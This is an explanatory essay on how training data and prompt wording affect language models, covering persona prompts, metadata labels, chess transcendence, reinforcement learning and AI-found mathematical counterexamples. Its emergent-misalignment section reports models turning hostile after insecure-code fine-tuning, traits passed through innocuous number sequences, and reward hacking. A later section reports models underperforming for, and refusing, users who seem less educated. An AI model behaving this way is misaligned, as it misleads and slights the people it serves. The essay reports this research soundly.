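*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) tried the opposite experiment, training models on text that most developers would remove. It further trained already pretrained models on trivial posts from Twitter/X, and trained other copies on control posts from the same site. The junk lowered the models' test scores, which is what "brain rot" means here, and later training meant to repair the damage did not fully undo it. The junk came late in training, which may have strengthened its effect.

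Removing bad text from training data can also have drawbacks. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained models with different amounts of toxic text, such as abuse and insults. Those trained on more of it wrote more toxic text at first. But they were also better at recognising toxicity, and they represented it more separately from other features of a text, which made it easier to suppress in post-training.

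If a model can't tell abuse from ordinary bluntness, training it to avoid abuse may also affect its bluntness, but a model that has seen plenty of both can learn the difference. Toxicity became harder to control, though, when the data contained too much toxic text. The experiment covered only toxicity, and nobody knows whether including insecure code or false medical advice would have the same effect.

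The same bad examples can harm or help a model, depending on whether it learns to recognise them as bad. Allen-Zhu and Li helped their models do this by labelling the useful texts. In the toxicity experiment, the models learned the distinction from the examples themselves.

### When bad code changes everything else

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, and it is "emergent" because it appears in areas that the training did not cover.

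*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of bad behavior at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

Training on secure code did not cause this change, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, such as a lesson on security. These comparisons show that the change came from the assistant writing vulnerable code without being asked, which it did only in the harmful version. In the educational version, it wrote vulnerable code on request.

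Fine-tuning more likely taught the model something about what kind of assistant would write such code than only how to reproduce sequences of code. If it had taught only the sequences, the reason for the request should have made little difference to the model's behaviour elsewhere. The code also contains no toxic remarks about other subjects that the model could have copied.

Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model treats 1% of assistants as malicious and 99% as well-meaning. A malicious assistant gives a user insecure code without warning in 50% of cases, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake in 5%. Each example is then ten times as likely to come from a malicious assistant:

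odds after two examples = (1/99) × 10 × 10 ≈ 1

Two examples raise the chance that the assistant is malicious from 1% to about 50%, and a third raises it to 91%. If a teacher has asked for insecure code, malicious and benign assistants provide it equally often, so the chance stays at 1%. The numbers are invented, and fine-tuning does not literally do this calculation, but it shows how the same code could lead to different conclusions about its writer.

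Evidence from inside the models fits this explanation. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction in a model's internal activity carried much of the misalignment. Adding it to a normal model made up to 50% of the answers misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model eliminated the misalignment. A collection of memorised programs would probably not work like this.

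The effect also occurs outside code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists later experiments in which researchers produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Misalignment can also follow from reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly.

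*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that a model can become misaligned by training on sequences of numbers written by another misaligned model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write the sequences. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. A person reading the remaining numbers would have found nothing wrong with them, so grading training examples one by one can miss what a model learns from them.

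A defender of the stochastic-parrot description could reply that the model's toxic answers still came from its pretraining data. That data contains plenty of villains, internet trolls and stories about evil computers, and fine-tuning may only have made the model draw on them more often. This is probably right, and it is compatible with a system that recombines patterns from its training text. But the experiment rules out the simpler idea that bad examples on one subject lead only to similar bad output on that subject.

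Bad examples are therefore more dangerous in one respect than the majority prediction implies, since a small set of them at the end of training can affect subjects on which the model's other examples were good. Adding good examples does not necessarily solve the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments from 2026 in which researchers diluted the harmful data with other data or followed it with harmless training. The models then looked normal in general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful examples.

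## How the wording of a prompt changes the quality of the answer

A prompt that resembles bad examples can also get worse answers from a model that was never fine-tuned on harmful data. A model trained on both careful and careless work about a subject can produce either kind, and the text in the prompt affects which it produces.

A prompt is evidence about the kind of document it comes from. Let k stand for a kind of document, such as a careful program or a careless one. A perfect imitator's prediction would then be:

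P(next token | prompt) = Σ P(k | prompt) × P(next token | prompt, k)

The sum covers every kind of document in the training data. The first factor is the chance that the prompt comes from a document of kind k, and the second is how such a document would continue. Two prompts can contain the same request but differ greatly in the first factor, as in the invented figures for secure password programs. The effect is easiest to study in base models, because no post-training has made good answers more likely.

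### Buggy code in the prompt

The best-known experiment is OpenAI's test of Codex, the family of models behind GitHub Copilot, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The researchers placed example code before a new programming task. Some examples were correct, and others contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that runs once too often or a single mistyped character. Code with such bugs often runs without an error message but gives the wrong answer. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones.

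The gap grew with model size, as one would expect if larger models are better imitators. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and leave bugs in 10% of their functions, while the other half are careless and leave bugs in 50%. A small model that can't distinguish the two groups writes buggy functions 30% of the time, whatever the prompt contains. A larger model that can distinguish them writes buggy functions 10% of the time after careful code and 50% of the time after careless code, so it gives worse help than the small model to a user whose own code has bugs.

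Telling Codex to write correct code helped only a little. In public code, a comment asking for correctness is probably a weaker sign of the quality of the code that follows than bugs in the preceding lines are. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so a plain request did not produce the best code it could write.

Another possible explanation is that the bugs merely confused the model, as any strange input might. The OpenAI researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, because they had chosen bugs of a kind common in public code. A year later, *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) reported that Codex also adjusted its output towards "anchors" (partial or misleading solutions in the prompt) and favoured output that resembled frequent training examples.

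Cleaning up the prompt doesn't remove every bug, however. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs that programmers had made and later fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave each model the code up to the faulty line and compared the next line it wrote with the buggy and fixed versions. On average, about 151 of a model's lines matched the fixed version, about 149 matched the buggy one, and the rest matched neither. GPT-4 got 12.27% of these lines right, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines.

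Of the models' bugs, 44.44% were identical to the programmer's original mistake, rising to 82.61% for GPT-4o. In one case, a program had to read the outlines of two shapes, and GPT-3.5 read the first shape twice, just as the programmer had. The prompt stopped before the mistake, so it contained no copy of the bug to imitate. The models may have memorised the file as it was before the fix, or the preceding code may lead both people and models to write the wrong line. In either case, a prompt without errors can still lead to a bad answer if the most likely continuation is wrong.

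Codex is long out of date, but current coding agents also work inside other people's code. In the 2026 finding, the security of that code affected the security of what agents added, which suggests that some of the effect has survived post-training.

### Source labels

A developer can make such cues explicit by labelling the training text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror. The code in a prompt then controlled what kind of text the model wrote. Given the words "A knife" and the Horror code, the model wrote about a scream and a weeping spider. With the Reviews code, it wrote that the knife did its job well and rated it 4.0. Given "My neighbor is", it wrote a complaint about a jerk with the Relationships code and described a threatened lawsuit over a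 swimming pool with the Legal code.

CTRL could also estimate which source was most likely to have produced a given text. This estimate is the first factor in the formula above. Keskar and colleagues demonstrated control over subject and style but did not test whether any label made the content more accurate.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. During the first 90% of training, they put the web address of each document's site, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before its text. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on average as an ordinary one trained on 50% more text.

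The researchers then put different addresses in front of test questions. The first two question sets in the table cover school science, the third everyday knowledge, and the fourth elementary science facts:

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
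| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

Only the supposed source changed between rows; the model, the questions and the answer options stayed the same. On CommonsenseQA, the model scored 7.3 points higher with the trivia site's address than with the forum's. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved the answers to everyday questions, so the model was responding to the words in the name and not just to sites in its training data.

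This answers the question left open by Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, in which a label on useful training texts helped a model remember them. Users can put such a label in a prompt and get better answers, but apparently only if the model has trained with labels. In a comparison across ten tests, well-chosen addresses raised the labelled model's average from 56.7 to 57.2 and the ordinary model's from 55.7 to 55.8. The gains were small even for the labelled model, perhaps because these prompts already contained five worked examples, which also indicate the kind of document to continue. (For offensive language the result was different, since a Wikipedia address reduced it in both models, though more in the labelled one.)

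Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, and the models were tiny by current standards, so the differences of a point or less mean little. Training with labels can also make a model worse at handling unlabelled text. A model trained without the final unlabelled phase scored 28.8 instead of 42.7 on ARC-Challenge when its prompts had no addresses. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, with artificial grammars, models trained with labels were worse at working out what kind of text they were reading from a short, unlabelled context. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed labels, such as full addresses or fine-grained quality scores, sped up training, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference.

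The OpenAI researchers suggested in 2021 that developers could label code by quality and then request the "high quality" label from the finished model. Users of a commercial chatbot can't know whether its developer did this, so they have little reason to expect that naming a good website in a prompt will help much.

### "You are an expert"

People use persona prompts to achieve the same thing in ordinary language. If expert writing is better than average writing, telling the model it is an expert might lead it to imitate the better part of its training data.

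Early results suggested that giving a model an expert identity improved its answers. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a detailed identity to suit each of 52,000 requests. For a question about the structure of an atom, the prompt described a physicist with a deep understanding of subatomic particles and the forces between them. When GPT-4 compared answers to 500 of the requests with and without the identity, it rated the expert's answer better in 48.5% of cases and the plain one better in 23%.

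However, GPT-4 judged which answer was better overall, and nobody checked the answers against known facts. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words compared with 108. Xu and colleagues took the extra length as a possible sign of thoroughness, but a judge may also prefer a longer answer that contains no more correct information. A simpler prompt, which only asked the model to imagine being an expert in the field, left the average length almost unchanged at 109 words.

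Studies that measured accuracy have mostly been less encouraging. At the University of Southern California, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, cite a 2024 study that found no reliable benefit from any of 162 roles, and two from 2025 in which role-playing or a change in prompt style made models less accurate. Their own experiments used twelve personas, eight of them experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and writing. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the personas lowered the scores of all five models in their main comparison:

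| Model | No persona | Average of all twelve personas | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

(The last two are small models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.)

The matching expert did about as badly as the average persona, so the claim to expertise can't be the main cause of the loss. Longer descriptions also did more harm than short ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. The largest losses may have a simpler cause. With the matching expert, Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.8% on the social science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Failing to recall some facts would not by itself push a score below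 chance, so the persona probably disrupted how the model chose or presented its answers.

The same personas improved other kinds of work. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10, detailed expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and by 0.60 for science and engineering. An email asking for feedback on a report included a subject line and a list of the feedback wanted when the model wrote as a writing expert, but neither when it wrote without a persona. On one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

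Scores for coding and mathematics fell when the prompt assigned a persona. Asked for the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, Mistral-7B correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but as a mathematics expert it began by wrongly counting nine outcomes below 3. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75, but the published uncertainties of 0.58 and 1.0, respectively, weaken this evidence.

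Most of the disagreement between the studies comes from what they measured. A persona can make an answer longer, better organised and more professional in tone, and a judge who compares whole answers will reward that. But the persona adds no facts, and tone earns no marks on an exam with fixed answers. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, mention early research in which role-playing also raised accuracy, by 10% to 60% on certain tasks, because it prompted models to reason in steps. Current reasoning models do this without being asked, so they have less to gain from a persona.

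Post-training has removed another reason for using personas. A base model given a medical question might continue it as a forum post, a joke or a textbook, and a sentence about a doctor could make the textbook more likely. A chat model's developers have trained it to answer as a knowledgeable assistant in every conversation. A user who writes "you are an expert" is asking for something close to what the model does by default.

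The sentence may also be poor evidence of quality. Gonzalez argued in January 2026 that such sentences rarely precede good work in the training data. A cardiologist writing for other cardiologists uses the right terms, gives doses in the right units and leaves out what every colleague knows, but doesn't open with "I am a leading cardiologist". By the logic of the formula, those features should shift the probabilities towards expert writing more than the title does. None of the studies described here compared the two directly, so the argument is plausible but untested.

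All the accuracy figures from Hu and colleagues come from small models, and the effect may be weaker in large ones. Hu and colleagues also developed a way to use personas selectively. They had each model compare its own answers with and without an expert persona, trained it on the persona answers it rated better, and added a switch that applied this training only to requests likely to benefit. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the overall score from 71.8 to 73.5, compared with 72.2 when the model always used the matching expert persona.

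### Common and rare wordings of the same question

McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 was sometimes more accurate when the input was likely text. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (*Adam's Law*, 2026) looked for the same effect in ordinary questions by comparing common and rare wordings. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite primary-school arithmetic problems ten times in simple, common words and ten times in rarer, more complex ones. They kept the most common and the rarest version of each problem, and discarded any set if one of three human annotators doubted that the meaning was the same. This left 738 pairs.

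To rank the versions, they multiplied the frequencies of the words in a sentence and took the root that corresponds to the number of words:

sentence frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

A three-word sentence whose words occur once in 100, once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 words has a frequency of about 1 in 2,150. Replacing the rarest word with one that occurs once in 1,000 raises this to about 1 in 460. The formula ignores word order, and the word frequencies come from public lists, not from any model's training data. A familiar proverb with one archaic word would count as rare.

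The common wordings did better with every model:

| Model | Arithmetic, rare wording | Arithmetic, common wording | Everyday knowledge, rare wording | Everyday knowledge, common wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 88.8% | 75.3% | 77.0% |

A gain of eight points from changing a few words is large. The arithmetic stayed the same, so the models must have been worse at reading the rare versions or at reasoning from them. But the rare wordings also required about two more years of schooling to read, by a standard readability formula, and had slightly more complicated grammar. People might well make more mistakes on them too, but the study had people check only the meaning.

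Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved an arithmetic problem in the rare wording, it also solved it in the common one. This is surprisingly consistent, since one would normally expect rewording hundreds of questions to turn at least a few right answers into wrong ones.

With DeepSeek-V3, common wordings also led to better translations from English into 99 of 100 languages, according to one standard measure. The measure may have favored them, because it counts words shared with a human translation of the original sentence, and a faithful translation of unusual English may share fewer. When the researchers compared only pairs with equally complicated grammar, the common versions still scored higher, so grammatical complexity, at least, doesn't explain the difference.

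This result gives the weak scarcity prediction a practical use. A question about a common subject can still be worded in a rare way, and the user can easily fix that by writing it more plainly. Technical terms are an exception, because the everyday word for a legal or medical concept often means something slightly different.

### Who the user seems to be

A prompt also gives evidence about the person who wrote it. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of invented or anonymised users before multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and a set of 1,000 school science questions. They compared the answers with those given when the same questions had no biography.

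On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all did significantly worse when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. Scores dropped most when it described someone who was both. The effects were smaller on the science questions, where GPT-4's decline for less educated users could have been due to chance. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the question seemed to be outside the user's experience of life in a small village.

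Scarce training material can't explain these failures, because the models answered the same questions correctly when the user seemed better educated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains prejudice against less educated people. They also suggest that human graders who knew less about a subject may have rewarded answers that confirmed their beliefs, which could have taught models to give less accurate answers to users who seem less educated. The refusals look more like a result of post-training than of imitation, since base models have no particular tendency to decline questions.

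The models are now old, and the researchers accept that the biographies they used were partly caricatures. They also changed only the biography, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone writes the question itself in a dialect or with grammar mistakes, which is how most models would receive questions from such a user.

Gupta and colleagues found more mixed results in a newer test on programming. They told two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, that they were assisting a developer with a certain nationality, gender and level of experience. They used 18 such descriptions and collected over 35,000 programs. The problems were purely technical, so the developer's background should have made no difference. Yet up to 65% of the responses referred to it, for example with a greeting in the developer's language.

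Gemini solved 1.54 percentage points fewer problems on average when the prompt contained a description, while GPT-OSS improved by 3.4% to 5.7% with each of the 18 descriptions. Prejudice against a particular group can't easily explain a gain with every description. The extra text itself may have changed how GPT-OSS worked, much as an unrelated persona improved the small reasoning models' open-ended answers in the tests by Hu and colleagues. The security of the code did not differ systematically between descriptions.

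The security software company CrowdStrike found differences in code security when prompts mentioned politics. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained only the task, and in 27.2% when the prompt added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The website Lawfare gives a figure of 16% for a Western open model without such additions, so DeepSeek-R1's 19% was not unusually high.

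TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that the test used 50 coding tasks, 121 variations of the prompt and five attempts at each combination, which makes 30,250 programs in total but only 250 for each variation. If the plain prompts also produced 250, a gap as large as that between 19% and 27.2% would arise by chance about one time in 35. With 121 variations, a few such gaps should appear even if politics had no effect. The result for Tibet alone is therefore weak evidence, but the reported pattern across several subjects that are sensitive in China, including Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, is stronger.

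Imitation of public code seems unlikely to explain this pattern, because programs for Tibetan organisations are surely too rare for a model to have learned that they are insecure. Post-training on how to handle these political subjects may have unintentionally affected the model's code, just as fine-tuning on insecure code affected answers on other subjects. CrowdStrike's test can't confirm this, since it examined only the model's output.

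### How to test a framing

These effects differ in size and direction between models, so advice about wording can easily be wrong for the model someone uses. A user can test a framing with a spreadsheet and a few hours of grading. A pension fund, for example, could check whether its chatbot answers members' questions better when the prompt begins "You are an experienced pensions adviser".

The fund should first collect a fixed set of real questions, preferably 100 or more, and write down what a correct answer to each must contain. It then sends every question to the same version of the model, with the same settings, in several forms that each differ from the plain question in one respect:

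| Version | Text added to the question |
|---|---|
| Plain | None |
| Persona | "You are an experienced pensions adviser" |
| Control | A harmless sentence of the same length that claims no expertise |
| Examples | Three other questions with good answers |
| Specification | A list of what the answer must cover and how to present it |
| Documents | The relevant pages of the fund's rules |

Without the control, the fund can't tell whether the persona helped or whether any extra sentence would have done the same. The test also needs more than one wording of the persona. In research on users' backgrounds, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group changed models' behaviour differently, because each cue also carries other information. A name, for example, may suggest an age and a social class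 as well as a nationality. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) cites a finding that models showed more bias when the demographic description was in the developer's instructions than when it was in the user's message.

The fund should ask each question in a new conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next. Because sampling is random, it should also collect several answers to each version of each question. Otherwise it may mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the wording.

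Graders must not know which version produced each answer. Someone else should shuffle the answers and delete giveaways such as "As a pensions adviser, I recommend", as Xu and colleagues did. Correctness, completeness and style need separate grades, since a persona may improve one and harm another, and refusals should be recorded separately. If a language model does the grading, it should see each pair of answers in both orders. Hu and colleagues counted a persona's answer as better only if it won both times, because such judges tend to favour an answer for its position or length.

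A comparison of two prompts depends only on the questions answered correctly under one and incorrectly under the other. Suppose adding a persona to the prompt turns 12 wrong answers into right ones and 4 right answers into wrong ones. On 100 questions, that is a gain of eight percentage points, but if the persona had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in thirteen. With 300 questions and the same proportions, 36 against 12, the chance is below one in a thousand. A user who tries twenty framings and keeps the best will nearly always seem to have found an improvement, so the chosen framing needs a second test on new questions.

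The comparison with the last three versions matters most, because a framing that helps a little may not be worth using if something else helps much more. In earlier tests, documents helped greatly with rare facts, and naming the security risks helped with web backends. Worked examples helped a lot on some tasks but barely at all in esoteric programming languages.

Examples, specifications and documents can give the model information it lacks, such as the fund's rules or what counts as a good answer. A persona can at best help the model use what it has already learned. If the persona still improves the answers once that material is in the prompt, the fund can keep it, but it should repeat the test when the developer replaces the model.

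## Output better than the training examples

A good prompt can bring out the better examples a model learned from, but that is no reason to expect output better than those examples. According to the ceiling prediction, a model's output can never be better than the best of its training examples. Researchers have tested this prediction with chess games and with training on rewards. Since May 2026, models have also produced solutions to previously unsolved mathematical problems.

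### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on games from the chess website Lichess, written as lists of moves. The models were never given a board or the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. To rate the models, the researchers had each play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program whose strength they had measured at several levels.

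At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. The first model was therefore rated about 450 points above the strongest players it had imitated. By the usual formula, a player with that advantage can expect to score about 93% of the points.

The low temperature was essential. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator chooses each move as often as its players do on average, and the average of their results can't be higher than the best player's. The ceiling prediction is therefore true for this kind of imitation. Zhang and colleagues proved this for the case in which every player is equally likely to have supplied each example.

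At a low temperature, the model plays the most probable move, so it can beat the players it learned from, just as a model could outscore writers whose wrong answers were scattered. This can also work when the players have different strengths. If each of three players understands one phase of the game and moves at random in the other two, the best move is still the most probable one in every phase.

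This works only if the players make different mistakes. If two of the three would make the same losing move, that move has a probability of 67%, and a low temperature makes the model play it every time.

The model trained on players up to 1500 did not get past 1500, probably for a related reason. Zhang and colleagues found that, in common positions, the players in this dataset agreed on their moves more than those in the weaker datasets did. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is much like a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders, but that more than random blunders separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. Averaging can remove the blunders but can't supply knowledge that all the players lack. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the researchers did not vary the players' agreement while keeping their strength fixed.

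Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%, so the model still played most positions imperfectly.

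The model also can't have chosen moves just by counting how often each was played in a given position, since most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data. It must have treated similar positions alike. Even so, Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and say it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### How rewards strengthen rare successes

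Averaging fails when most attempts contain the same mistake. A test can still pick out the few that avoid it. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 100. If it makes 100 attempts and a verifier checks them all, the chance of at least one correct solution is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With 300 attempts, the chance is 95%. Selection alone can therefore turn a model that nearly always fails into a system that nearly always succeeds.

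Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards then changes the model so that it needs fewer attempts to produce a correct answer. If training uses groups of eight attempts, about 92% of the groups at first contain no correct attempt and don't change the model. Nearly all the other groups contain exactly one. That correct attempt has an advantage (its reward minus the group's average) of +0.875, so later attempts become slightly more likely to follow the same method.

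If each round of training doubled the odds of success, they would go from 1:99 to 2:99, then 4:99, and so on:

| Rounds of training | Correct attempts | Groups the model can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 8% |
| 1 | 2% | 15% |
| 3 | 7% | 46% |
| 5 | 24% | 89% |
| 7 | 56% | 99% |
| 10 | 91% | 52% |

The doubling is an invented figure, and real progress would probably be slower at the start, when few groups contain a success. But the table shows how a solution that was rare in the model's output, and perhaps in its training data, can become its usual answer. The last column falls at the end because the model also learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts are correct.

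Training that rewards correct attempts can't improve a model on a problem it never solves. A success rate of one in a billion is no better in practice, because the model will probably never produce a correct attempt during training. But a method the model learns on easier problems could raise its success rate on a harder one from almost nothing to 1%, which is high enough for rewards to raise it further. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how often this happens.

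### Whether the training adds new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them on all the mathematics tests when given tens or hundreds of attempts. A base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems on one test than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

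An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 1% of its attempts. After training, it solves 60 of them in 80% of its attempts but never solves the other 40:

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved by the base model | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48 |
| 16 | 15 | 60 |
| 256 | 92 | 60 |

Training has made the model much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has also reduced the range of problems the model can solve.

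With hundreds of attempts, a model might also reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest primary-school problems it had solved, where fewer than 5% of its attempts were right. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They also found that the base models already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning. They concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

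These results come from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the main mathematics experiments used rewards from only two standard sets of problems. Such training gives a model little opportunity to discover new methods. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time, and expected more from longer training and from letting a model interact with its environment over many turns. (In the Brainfuck tests, unlimited test runs likewise helped far more than separate attempts did.)

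In ProRL, also from 2025, researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that it solved some problems its base model never solved, however many attempts they allowed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model if the training follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. Starting with easier problems would be the way around a near-zero success rate on the harder ones.

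Sampling can't fully settle the question. A base model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, so "never solved" always means "not solved in the attempts made". Given enough attempts, even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. It is therefore more useful to compare models over a number of attempts that someone could realistically run.

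Both sides of the dispute compare a model trained with rewards to its base model, whereas the ceiling prediction compares a model's output to its training texts. If a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, and no training text contains a solution that good, its output has already passed the ceiling. Training with rewards then makes such solutions common enough to be useful, whether or not it adds anything new.

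The strongest models of late 2026 have not resolved the disagreement. They solve much harder problems than those in the 2025 experiments, but OpenAI has not released the model behind most of its mathematical results, so outsiders can't test how often that model's base version would succeed.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

Open problems in mathematics provide a stricter test of the ceiling prediction, because no training text contains the answer. The first widely discussed success came on the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to determine how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that points arranged in a square grid were close to the best possible. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found an infinite family of better arrangements, whose advantage grows as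 a fixed power of *n*. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

In July, an AI model helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, and the disproof is short enough to print. The conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return the same number of results, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible locally, meaning that two different inputs close to each other can't give the same output. The conjecture was that such a map must then be reversible everywhere.

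Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced this map in three dimensions:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the condition. But three different inputs give the same output:

| x | y | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
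| −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |

Nobody can tell from the output which input produced it, so the map isn't reversible and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is therefore false in every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case remains open. A reader can check the table with school algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the result with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Others published checks in Lean, a similar program, on the day of the announcement.

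The map is easy to check but hard to find. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. For a map of this complexity, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must all cancel, while each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to choose. Brute force would therefore be very unlikely to find one.

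Tao then rebuilds the example with fewer apparent coincidences. A cubic polynomial with three different roots can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. All three pairs multiply to the same cubic, so three inputs give the same output. But a small change to the factors can't swap a root of one with a root of the other, so the map is still locally reversible. The hard part is finding a version of this construction that uses exactly three free numbers. Most of the ingredients are standard algebra, but mathematicians combined them this way only after seeing the counterexample.

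People also contributed to the discovery. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with the work that led to the map. Fortune (2026) notes that Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on problems of this kind. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do when an expert asks the questions than of what it would do for a beginner.

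### An exponent that most people did not expect

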